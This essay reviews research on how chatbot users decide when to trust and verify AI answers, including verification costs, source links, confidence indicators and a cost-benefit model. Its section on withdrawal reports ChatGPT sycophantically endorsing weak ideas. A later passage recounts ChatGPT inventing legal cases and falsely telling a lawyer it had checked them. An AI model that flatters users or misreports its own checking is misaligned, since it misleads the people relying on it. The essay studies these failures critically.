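*Verification Without Distrust* found no link between trust and checking among 153 frequent chatbot users, although researchers often assume that people check less the more they trust. The correlation was .01, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no linear relationship. About two thirds of participants agreed that they double-checked chatbot information before acting on it, but only 37% agreed that they generally trusted the chatbot's answers. Some people check as a routine, even when they trust the chatbot. One participant wrote that they usually trusted it when they had given it all the necessary data, but always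 checked anyway.

The result is limited because the survey measured trust and checking with only one self-report question each. Most participants were students, and about three quarters were in computing or engineering, so they may have been unusually used to checking. Without five participants who gave the same answer to every item, the correlation between trust and checking was −.12 (95% confidence interval −.28 to .04). This makes a strong link unlikely, but people who trust more may still check a little less.

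The questions were also too general to detect epistemic safeguarding. Suppose a student accepts every answer about biology and double-checks every answer about law. This student might reasonably choose the middle of the scale both when asked whether they generally trust the chatbot and when asked whether they double-check. Their responses would indicate moderate trust and occasional checking, but would not show that their checking depends entirely on their trust within each subject. Nearly half of the participants chose the midpoint for trust, though it is unknown how many did so for this reason. Researchers could find out by asking about each subject separately.

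Estimates of how many people check vary widely. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38% said they always verified chatbot answers, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. They also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on chatbot output without verifying it. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people about how they look for health information. Of the 63 who used chatbots, only 12 cross-checked what they found, and 30 followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for information from search engines, so users may have treated chatbot answers as something to read rather than act on.

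These surveys asked different people different questions, which partly explains why their results vary. People probably also overstate how much they check. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they verified everything but admitted accepting summaries uncritically, and none of CNTI's interviewees, who demonstrated their chatbot use on screen, verified information systematically. If few people check every answer, the realistic alternative to epistemic safeguarding is often to check occasionally, on a hunch or when the stakes are high.

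### Withdrawing from advice and emotional support

Some people use chatbots only for certain purposes. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people on Reddit's ChatGPT forum reacted to sycophancy in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. They used 73 related keywords to collect 3,600 posts from the second half of 2025, along with about 140,000 comments, and sorted them into themes.

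Some users noticed sycophancy because they knew the subject. One, who was building a startup, deliberately suggested weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others detected it by comparing chatbots or asking the same question in different ways. Users responded by writing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, skipping over the compliments or switching to another chatbot. By a rough keyword count, custom instructions came up in about 8% of the discussion.

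A few users stopped using the chatbot for some purposes. One decided never again to treat it as a companion or ask it for recommendations, and others used it only for practical tasks. Like people who practise epistemic safeguarding, they ruled out a whole area of use in advance. However, they did so because of flattery or a sense of being manipulated, and their approach guards against bad encouragement and emotional dependence more than false statements.

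The two limits can rule out very different uses. Most people know their own lives better than any school subject, and would notice if a chatbot got the facts of a quarrel with their sister wrong. The quarrel therefore seems like a safe topic if familiarity is the test. But knowing what happened does not tell them whether the chatbot's advice is good, or whether it would have sided with the sister if she had asked. A user who stops seeking personal advice from chatbots avoids this problem, but loses something that others on the forum valued highly, including people dealing with trauma or isolation who said that the chatbot's encouragement had helped them.

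The study shows that these reactions exist, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. It sampled only people who chose to write about the problem on one forum, and a comment about giving something up doesn't prove that the writer did.

Academics also divide up their use of AI. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction*, interviewed 31 of them about research and teaching and identified five relationships: epistemic abstention, instrumental reliance, contingent delegation, co-agency collaboration and authority displacement. As the names suggest, these range from keeping AI out of one's intellectual work to letting it become the authority. The relationships differ in how people assess AI, what kind of trust they have in it and how they see their own standing as people who know things.

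None of the five is the same as epistemic safeguarding. Contingent delegation sounds closest, but users may delegate on conditions other than being able to check the result. An earlier version of the study, *Classifying Epistemic Relationships in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), describes people's roles as changing with context, so the same academic may have different relationships with AI in different parts of their work. Someone who practises epistemic safeguarding might delegate in their own field and abstain outside it. In a typology like this, the strategy would appear as a pattern of switching between relationships rather than as a separate relationship.

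The table compares the main approaches. It leaves out misuse (too much reliance) and disuse (too little) because these are judgements about the result, and any of the approaches can lead to either.

| Approach | What the user varies | What prompts it | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic safeguarding | The subjects in which to rely on a chatbot | The user's belief that they could spot a wrong answer | Errors the user would not notice | Correct answers in unfamiliar subjects |
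| Algorithm aversion | Confidence in the algorithm as a whole | Seeing it make a mistake | Further mistakes by the algorithm | Results better than a person's |
| Algorithm appreciation | How far to move towards the advice | Believing that an algorithm produced it | The user's own mistakes | Accepting more of the algorithm's mistakes |
| Epistemic vigilance | Whether to believe a particular claim | Signs of an unreliable source, or conflict with existing beliefs | Claims that seem wrong | True claims that seem wrong |
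| Adjusting to the stakes | How much care to take | The consequences of a mistake | Expensive errors | Small errors, and time spent on important answers |
| Checking answer by answer | Which answers to accept | Habit | Any error that a check can expose | Time spent on every answer |
| Withdrawing from advice and emotional support | The purposes for which to use a chatbot | Flattery and automatic agreement | Bad encouragement and dependence | Support that some people value |

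### Calibrated trust or disuse?

Someone who relies on a chatbot only for familiar subjects avoids errors they would not notice, but also gives up correct answers on unfamiliar ones. Whether this is a sensible adjustment or disuse depends partly on what one thinks reliance should achieve.

Epistemic safeguarding resembles calibrated trust in that users rely on the chatbot for some subjects and not others, an example of what Lee and See call functional specificity. In familiar subjects, their trust can also rise and fall with the chatbot's performance. In unfamiliar subjects, they don't know how accurate the chatbot is, so they cautiously decline to rely on it.

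Another argument for this reading is that accuracy is not all that matters. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes between reliance that tracks correct output and reliance that is warranted, given the particular user, system and answer. Someone who accepts everything a very accurate chatbot tells them about tenancy law will usually be right, but they cannot tell whether any single answer is wrong. A historian who recognises the treaty date a chatbot gives has a reason to accept that particular answer. Epistemic safeguarding tries to ensure that users have such reasons.

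The argument for calling epistemic safeguarding disuse starts from a definition of appropriate reliance based only on results. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) considers a person and an AI system that each produce an answer. In this account, reliance is appropriate when the person is wrong and follows a correct AI, or is right and ignores an incorrect one. If both are right or both are wrong, it makes no difference which answer the person chooses. People are most often wrong in subjects they don't know, so following a correct chatbot would help them most there, but epistemic safeguarding forbids it. In familiar subjects, where the strategy allows reliance, the person more often has the right answer already. The chatbot can still save them time, but it has fewer mistakes to correct.

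The strategy is also poorly suited to calibrating trust, because its limits depend on the user's knowledge of a subject and not on the chatbot's accuracy. In the earlier example, a user who ruled out tenancy law gave up 35 correct answers to avoid 15 wrong ones. If the chatbot had been as accurate in law as it was in biology, the same user would still have ruled out tenancy law, giving up 49 correct answers to avoid one wrong one.

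Distrust can perpetuate itself. Lee and See point out that people are unlikely to use a system they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do and their trust is unlikely to grow. They cite an experiment in which trust failed to recover fully after a machine became more reliable, possibly because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how it was performing. Similarly, a student who stopped using chatbots for history after seeing GPT-5's mistakes in the autumn of 2025 might not notice if later models became much better at it.

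People can avoid this problem with chatbots because they can look at an answer without acting on it. Lee and See note that this is true of automation that supplies information, such as a system that highlights possible targets, but not of automation that runs a pump. The student could occasionally ask ten history questions, compare the answers with a textbook and reconsider the limit, which would make the strategy more like calibrated trust. This would take some work, and ten correct answers would not rule out a substantial error rate.

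Epistemic safeguarding is a decision about when to rely on a chatbot, so it is separate from calibrated trust but compatible with it. Someone with calibrated trust may correctly believe that a chatbot is right about 90% of legal questions and still refuse to rely on it because they could not spot the wrong answers. By Dzindolet and colleagues' definition, this refusal is disuse only if relying on the chatbot would have left the person better off. A tenant facing eviction who can get free advice from a lawyer probably would not be better off relying on the chatbot. For easy, low-stakes questions, which current chatbots usually answer correctly, following a strict version of the rule probably is disuse.

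Familiar subjects carry the opposite risk, which Parasuraman and Riley call misuse. Both readings assume that users can recognise wrong answers in these subjects, and a user who wrongly believes they can will accept errors where they feel safe.

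## What it takes to verify an answer

To recognise a wrong answer, a user has to check it against something other than the chatbot's own assurance. They can compare the answer with what they already know, try it out and look at the result, or look it up in an independent source. Epistemic safeguarding relies only on the first two methods. Most experiments on checking gave people questions they could not answer from memory, so these experiments do not test the strategy, but they do show how much time and effort checking takes and how often it works.

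### Three kinds of check

Checking an answer against your own knowledge takes little more time than reading it, but you need to know the point in question, or enough about the subject for a wrong answer to look odd. For *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, Blease, Jones and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 people who had a rare disease or a child with one. One parent had caught a chatbot giving the wrong number of exons (segments of a gene) for the gene MED13L, and mistaking one type of mutation for another in a genetic report. The parent knew some genetics, and Blease and colleagues think most users might have missed these errors. This kind of check also misses any error that you already believe.

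Trying out an answer can take much less knowledge than producing it. Suppose a chatbot gives *x* = 2 as the solution of *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0. Substituting 2 for *x* gives 4 − 10 + 6 = 0, so 2 is a solution. The user can do this arithmetic without knowing how to solve a quadratic equation. However, the substitution does not reveal that the chatbot left out the other solution, *x* = 3. Running code has a similar weakness, since a script that works on last year's invoices may fail on this year's.

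Checking the result can also repeat a mistake in how the chatbot set up the problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board, starting with one grain and doubling the number on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. Repeating the calculation would not have revealed the error, but one participant, who had at first accepted the answer, noticed it after looking at sources.

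Looking an answer up requires the least knowledge of the subject. The user must still find a source, judge whether to believe it and understand it well enough to compare it with the answer. The time this takes varies. A user may find a drug's starting dose in its leaflet within a minute, while the postgraduates who checked citations for Fan and colleagues spent around ten hours on about 120 claims. Looking an answer up misses errors that the source shares, and it is impossible when the user cannot find a source.

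A page that a chatbot cites may be unreliable, or it may be reliable but not support the answer. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes a test for both problems, which breaks each answer into single claims and compares every claim with the cited page, but few users would check an answer this thoroughly.

### When checking is easier than answering

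Epistemic safeguarding is useful only if people can check some answers more easily than they can produce them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that when an AI system explains its recommendation, the explanation improves people's decisions only if it helps them verify the recommendation.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI system reports that the maze has a way through, a person can confirm this only by solving the maze. If the system also draws the route, the person only has to check that the line never crosses a wall. They compare this to a family of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. With 30 points there are about 200 trillion possible colourings, but checking a finished one only requires looking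 at each connection once.

The advantage disappears if the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest. A line drawn to one exit shows that a person can get there, but not that the other exits are further away. Checking that takes most of the original work. Many questions people ask chatbots are like this. A user can confirm that a court case exists and that the chatbot reported it accurately, but still not know whether a more important case contradicts it.

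Fok and Weld also describe an AI system that labels a film review as positive and highlights enthusiastic sentences about the special effects as evidence. Those sentences do appear in the review, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The reader can check the label only by reading the whole review, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

Even in the original maze, seeing that a line crosses a wall rules out that route but doesn't show that the maze has no good route. Similarly, a chatbot can give a bad argument for a true conclusion. A user who spots the flaw then has to work out the answer from scratch or risk rejecting something correct.

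Checking an answer always takes some knowledge of what a right answer looks like. A person checking the maze has to know that routes cannot cross walls. Fok and Weld link this to older research on group problem-solving, according to which a member who has the solution can persuade the others only if they know enough to recognise it. Matters of taste or judgement may have no demonstrably correct answer, so nobody can verify a chatbot's opinion of a poem as they can verify a route.

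When checking is easy, even a poor system can help. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI system that is right only 10% of the time. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. If they can always tell when the system is right, they can accept its answer then and use their own judgement otherwise. Avery's accuracy then rises to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake's to 55%. Real checks are less reliable, and they take time.

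To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published experiments by whether the AI system's explanation let people verify its answer. In all five results where it did, the person and the system together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such benefit and three were unclear. The pattern is striking, but five is a small number, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already public.

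### The cost of checking

People may not check an answer even when they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people to test whether they check more when checking is easier. Participants chose a maze's true exit from four options, helped by a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the system's choice, while others also saw its route, which ran through a wall whenever the choice was wrong.

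On small and medium mazes, seeing the route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Solving a maze that size by hand is laborious, but following a line through it is still fairly easy. In later experiments, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow and check, such as a highlighted line instead of written directions like "left, up, right". They also did so when a correct answer earned them more money.

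These results suggest that people roughly weigh the effort of checking against the likely consequences of an error, so accepting a wrong answer is partly a decision to save effort. But Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes because they need no special knowledge, so anyone willing to make the effort can check the answer. By contrast, a tenant who does not know what makes an eviction notice valid would have to learn some law before checking one.

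### Source links

Chatbots often give links so that users can check their answers. Kim and colleagues tested how well this works in an experiment with 308 people in August 2024. Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no style questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

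| What Theta provided | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and links | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

When Theta gave an answer without an explanation or links, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. But chatbots usually explain their answers, and when Theta gave both an explanation and links, participants accepted wrong answers about as often as when it gave neither.

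Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. People spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. When Theta was wrong, they gave the right answer 37% of the time after clicking and 24% of the time without clicking. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for all of this difference. Even after clicking, people got most of these questions wrong. The sources in the study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but those linked in everyday use will often be worse.

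A contradiction within the answer was also a useful warning. Asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Spotting the contradiction about Brazil takes simple arithmetic, but only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

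### Confidence indicators and verification buttons

A chatbot could instead show how confident it is, so that users know which answers to check. Warren, Eser and colleagues studied this idea in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), using interviews, a survey of 1,000 American AI users and an experiment with 5,151 more. The eight people they interviewed all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was but disagreed about what a confidence score would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that".

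In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong plant advice was to water it every day. The physics problem was to find the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with 4 newtons on a frictionless surface. The wrong answer was 8 metres per second squared, the product of the two numbers, instead of 2, the force divided by the mass. Anyone who remembers that force equals mass times acceleration can see that 8 would require 16 newtons. But the wrong answer also misquoted the law, so someone who did not remember it could have checked the arithmetic and found no error.

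Participants rated the answer's accuracy on a five-point scale. Some also saw a confidence indicator, which Warren and colleagues had set to high or low without regard to correctness. In this group, right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Answers marked high-confidence also averaged 3.77, and those marked low-confidence 3.62. The indicator therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, though both effects were small. An indicator that tracked accuracy would be more useful, but users would still have little basis for telling a good indicator from a bad one.

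The participants could not click on anything or act on the answer, and they may have paid less attention than they would to a question of their own. Still, the small gap between right and wrong answers contrasts with the survey, where 95% of people were at least somewhat confident they could judge a chatbot's accuracy. Only 14 of the 1,000 (1.4%) said they always verified answers, compared with 38% in Ryser and colleagues' survey. Warren and colleagues asked about seven specific ways of checking, which may have made people less likely to answer "always".

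A button that checks the answer might work better than a warning icon. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar gave 477 people false health information from an AI assistant, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant was chattier. Some versions showed a small warning icon, some had a button for checking the answer, which people either could or had to click, and some had neither. According to Penn State's account of the study, McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), trust fell only among people who clicked the button. When clicking was optional, nearly half of people did it.

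The study is good evidence that checking an answer affects people more than being reminded that the chatbot may be wrong. It cannot show whether the button helps people tell true answers from false ones, because all the answers were false, and a button that made people doubt everything would have done equally well.

### Does checking lead to the right answer?

Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, found almost no link between checking information and reaching the right answer. They watched 22 people research four health questions using a web search engine, a chatbot built on the now very old GPT-3.5, or both. They noted when participants judged whether a source was trustworthy, decided which of several sources was better, looked for agreement between sources, or compared an answer with what they already knew. Across 88 sessions, the correlation between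 using at least one of these tactics and ending with the right answer was 0.03.

Checking may still help. People tended to use both the chatbot and the search engine on harder questions, and they checked more when they used both, so the difficulty of the questions could have hidden a benefit. The study also had so few sessions that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The checking tactics were often superficial, too. The most common was judging a source by where it came from, which takes little effort and does not test the answer itself.

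Searching sometimes made people less accurate and more confident. Before searching, 59% correctly answered whether traction, a treatment that stretches the spine, helps low back pain. (It does not, according to the medical review the researchers used.) Afterwards only 14% did, but average confidence had risen from 2.1 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. But on whether melatonin helps with jet lag, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 95%.

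People who used only the chatbot had started out more confident than those who used both tools, but Mayerhofer and colleagues did not find that they were more likely to have been right. Only one of the 17 chatbot-only sessions included any of the verification tactics. These sessions are the study's closest example of epistemic safeguarding, because people relied on the chatbot where they felt surer of the answer. But most participants were unfamiliar with all four topics, so feeling surer did not mean they knew the subject.

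### Circular checks

Some checks only appear to be independent. One parent in Blease and colleagues' survey wrote, "I also use two or more AI tools as cross reference". Blease and colleagues warn that such checking may happen in a "closed informational loop", in which people compare AI systems with each other and with online sources but not with a clinician. Only 23 of the 115 respondents had discussed AI-generated information with a clinician, although 52 had never used AI for the disease and so may have had nothing to discuss.

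A second chatbot is useful as a check only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 90 right. If their errors are unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 81 questions and both to be wrong on about one, so the answers they agree on would be wrong about 1% of the time. Now suppose they learned from much of the same text and eight of their ten errors are the same. They agree on 96 questions and are wrong on eight of those, or about 8%, which is only slightly better than the 10% error rate of one chatbot alone.

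Asking the same chatbot again is an even weaker check, because whatever caused the error is likely to cause it again. In Kim and colleagues' sessions with ChatGPT, participants tried their questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain its answer step by step. They became more confident in 19 of 47 cases but changed their answer in only three. Some said they were more confident because ChatGPT had repeated itself.

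Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement. If two chatbots give different answers to a factual question, at least one is wrong, and the user knows to look further. A few participants in Kim and colleagues' study avoided an error by asking about the same piece of information repeatedly.

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer may search the web and find an article written with the same chatbot, which looks like a second source but has the same origin as the first. A chatbot may also cite such an article to support its answer. Users can avoid this by looking for a source that does not depend on AI-written text, such as an official record, a measurement or a book that is older than chatbots.

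Blease and colleagues' warning is probably too broad if it covers every online source a chatbot suggests. Another parent always asked for references to verify the answer. If those references lead to a paper by geneticists and the parent reads it, the chatbot has only helped find the evidence. One of Mayerhofer and colleagues' participants asked the chatbot which studies supported its answer about antioxidants and fertility, and ended up with the right answer.

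### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check an answer that is far too long for any user to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. He made it with the company's chatbot, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, so reading one line a second without a break would take more than six months. But it is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

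The next day, mathematicians and programmers who work on Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria. The formal statement of the hypothesis must be right, the code must compile without errors, it must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several checking programs accepted the proof.

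*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, reports that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled and that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, or basic assumptions. An independently written checker went through the full proof in under half an hour.

Sutherland ran these tests with Claude Code, a version of the AI that had helped to write the proof. The checking programs, not Claude, determined whether the proof was valid, so the check was not circular. They apply fixed rules, so persuasive writing does not affect the result, and other people ran them too. Several of the programs were written by different people in different programming languages, so they are unlikely to share a fault that would let the same bad step through.

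Proof checkers cannot tell whether a formal statement means what people think it means. For example, the Riemann hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) have a real part of one half, apart from a well-understood set called the trivial zeros. Suppose somebody wrote a formal statement that covered only zeros with a real part greater than one. There are no such zeros, so the statement would be true and fairly easy to prove. A checker would accept the proof, even though it would have no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis.

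Somebody therefore has to read the statement. In this case, experts had already vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis, which had been added to Mathlib in a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported on in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Alpöge's proof had to match that statement, which other people had written before the proof existed, so there was little room for an accidental or convenient change of meaning.

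The release also proves related results about a wider family of functions, which have their own formal statements. *The Twenty Lines*, an online guide from Artificial Wasteland, goes through the twenty or so lines that state all the results and shows what would happen without particular clauses. Two of the additional statements use a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros whose real part is not one half. Changing "greater than zero" to "at least zero" would make those statements false, and a reader needs to know some number theory to see why.

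Machine checking greatly reduces how much a user has to understand. A number theorist who can judge a theorem's twenty-line statement can rely on its 17-million-line proof, even if they could not follow the argument. This fits epistemic safeguarding because the number theorist still uses their own knowledge to decide what the result means. Someone who cannot read the statement has to trust the experts who vetted it.

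Most questions people ask chatbots have no formal statement that a computer could check. To check whether an eviction notice is valid, for example, a program would need the relevant law and all the facts in a precise form. The tenant would have to know whether any law or fact was missing, which is much of what they wanted the chatbot to tell them.

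## The case for restricting reliance, tested with numbers

For most questions, no program can check a chatbot's answer, so people have to decide whether to rely on it using whatever knowledge they have. The argument for epistemic safeguarding runs as follows:

1. Chatbots sometimes give wrong answers.
2. Wrong answers carry no reliable outward sign.
3. Users catch more wrong answers in familiar subjects than in unfamiliar ones.
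4. Wrong answers that users do not catch are costly.
5. Therefore, users should rely on chatbots only in familiar subjects.

Nobody appears to have compared people who follow the strategy with people who don't. The evidence for each premise comes from research on related questions, and the numbers in the worked example below are invented.

### The premises

Every current chatbot makes mistakes. The rate ranges from about one response in twenty for GPT-5 in ordinary use to more than one in five for Claude Fable 5.1 on very hard questions. Better models may not remove the problem. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, traces uneven reliability to uneven coverage, with dense knowledge in some areas and almost none in others. In its model, average reliability improves as coverage grows, but some questions are still likely to get wrong answers.

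Average scores can also understate the risk, because a question is more likely to fall into a large gap in a model's knowledge than a small one. Suppose there are two gaps, one 1 unit wide and the other 9. Their average width is 5 units. But nine out of ten questions that fall into a gap will fall into the wider one, so the gap a question falls into is 8.2 units wide on average.

The second premise, about outward signs, holds for most errors but not all. Chatbots write fluently whether or not they are right. The philosopher P.D. Magnus therefore argues in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that readers cannot treat a chatbot's expert style as a sign of knowledge, as they often can with a person's. Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not help. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (2025) that people and four language models both tended to be overconfident when researchers asked them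 to predict their own performance on tasks such as trivia questions.

Users can reject some bad answers even in subjects they don't know. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can see that two of the three names are wrong without knowing what the thesis is. But an answer without such obvious errors may still be false.

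People with a little knowledge of a subject can catch many more errors. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* (Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues) reports that ChatGPT, asked in March 2023 when the Mona Lisa was painted, answered 1802. Anyone who knows that Leonardo da Vinci died in 1519 would notice the mistake. This supports the third premise, but a difference between familiar and unfamiliar subjects isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Users must also catch most of the errors in the familiar ones, and even trained people can fail to do so. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, physicians reasoned significantly worse about diagnoses when ChatGPT's suggestions contained deliberate errors.

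The harm from an uncaught error depends on what the user does with the answer. A wrong date in a pub quiz loses the user a point. In 2023, a judge fined two American lawyers $5,000 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked. The lawyers made this mistake in their own profession, where they should have been familiar with the subject.

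Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises concern only wrong answers, but someone who stops relying on a chatbot in unfamiliar subjects gives up right answers too. The argument also needs the premise that the avoided errors would have done more harm than the lost right answers would have done good.

### The value of asking

The average value of asking a chatbot a question, *V*, can be written as:

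*V* = *a*(1 − *f*)*g* − (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*

Here *a* is the chatbot's accuracy, *d* is the detection rate (the share of wrong answers that the user notices), and *f* is the share of right answers that the user rejects. The gain from accepting a right answer is *g*, the loss from an uncaught error is *L*, and the value of the time spent checking is *c*. A rejected answer counts as zero before subtracting *c*.

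Suppose a user measures gains and losses in minutes and the chatbot is right 95% of the time in every subject. In familiar subjects, the user catches most errors but gains little, because they could have worked out the answer fairly quickly themselves. In unfamiliar subjects, they gain more but catch few errors. They also spend less time checking and reject fewer right answers, because they see less to object to.

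| | Familiar subject | Unfamiliar subject |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (*a*) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Right answers wrongly rejected (*f*) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gain from a right answer (*g*) | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Loss from an uncaught error (*L*) | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Cost of checking (*c*) | 0.5 minutes | 0.1 minutes |
| Value of asking (*V*) | about 1.1 minutes | about 8.3 minutes |
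| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 1.1% | 4.6% |

In the familiar subject, right answers save 0.95 × 0.95 × 2 = 1.805 minutes on average. Uncaught errors lose 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.2 minutes and checking takes 0.5, so the net gain is 1.105 minutes. In the unfamiliar subject, the same calculation gives 9.31 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 8.31 minutes. The net gain is more than seven times as large there, even though an accepted answer is about four times as likely to be wrong. A user who followed epistemic safeguarding would rely on the chatbot only in the familiar subject and so give up the larger gain.

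Using a chatbot on unfamiliar topics stops saving time overall when an uncaught error wastes more than about 205 minutes. If accuracy is only 70%, that threshold falls to about 25 minutes.

The limit also depends on how often the chatbot declines to answer when unsure. On the hard factual questions described earlier, Fable 5.1 got about 68% right and 22% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. If declined questions count as neither a gain nor a loss and the user's other numbers stay the same, relying on Fable 5.1 in an unfamiliar subject is worthwhile as long as an error sets the user back less than about 33 minutes. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the limit is about 125 minutes.

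However, high losses alone do not make epistemic safeguarding the best policy. In the example with 95% accuracy, it is not the best policy at any level of loss. Familiar use stops being worthwhile when the loss reaches about 131 minutes, sooner than unfamiliar use, because there is so little to gain from it. Between 131 and 205 minutes, the user should ask only about unfamiliar subjects, and above 205 they should not rely on the chatbot at all.

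Either of two changes would make restricting use to the familiar subject the best policy. First, the user could catch more errors. If they caught 95% of errors in the familiar subject instead of 80%, using the chatbot there would save time on average until an uncaught error lost them about 522 minutes, and the restriction would be the best policy for any loss between 205 and 522 minutes. Second, errors could do less damage in the familiar subject. People may notice and repair a mistake in their own field within minutes, whereas a tenant who misunderstands housing law may not find out until a court hearing. If an uncaught error loses the user 20 minutes in the familiar subject and 300 in the unfamiliar one, asking the chatbot saves an average of 1.1 minutes in the first and loses 4.3 in the second.

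The result also depends on what the user would do otherwise. The formula compares asking the chatbot with going without an answer, but a tenant may have free access to a lawyer and a student may have a textbook. The gain should then include only what the chatbot adds to those sources, such as the time it saves. It could be close to zero for the tenant and large for someone with nobody to ask.

### Help where it is needed least

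The obvious objection to epistemic safeguarding is that relying on a chatbot is safest where people need help least. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), a law firm's review of American cases, includes an expert witness who used a language model to double-check, and whose testimony the court refused to exclude. An expert who already has an opinion risks little by using a chatbot this way, but also gains little unless it finds a mistake. The people who most need an answer usually could not have produced one themselves, like the Nigerian contractor who wrote part of a proposal in an unfamiliar field.

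Defenders of the strategy can reply that averages are a poor guide when a loss is very large or irreversible. In the example, a user accepts a wrong answer to 4.5% of unfamiliar questions. If errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one wrong answer over 20 such questions is about 60%, compared with 18% over 20 familiar questions. If that wrong answer makes someone miss the deadline to appeal against an eviction, saving ten minutes on each of the other questions does not make up for it.

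This is a good reason not to rely on a chatbot for the deadline, but it doesn't apply to harmless questions about housing law. It also applies to familiar subjects, because an 18% chance of a disaster is still far too high. The reply therefore justifies caution when the stakes are high more than it justifies limiting reliance to familiar subjects.

Looking things up is often better than either relying on the chatbot or giving up. Suppose that spending two minutes with an independent source raises the user's chance of detecting an error in the unfamiliar subject from 10% to 90%. The extra checking is not worth the time if an error would waste 20 minutes, but it is if an error would waste more than about 48 minutes. Asking the chatbot and then looking the answer up remains worthwhile until an error would waste more than 24 hours. Epistemic safeguarding permits this as long as the user acts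 on the source. The calculation holds only if a clear source exists, as it does for a drug's dose, and the user can understand it.

Real users don't know the numbers in the table. They may misjudge their own detection rate. Live Science's *The more that people use AI* describes a study in which chatbot users at every skill level trusted the answers too much. In an unfamiliar subject, users also have to estimate the chatbot's accuracy without being able to judge its answers. Philosophers have long studied the similar problem of how laypeople can reasonably believe experts.

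### Depending on what others know

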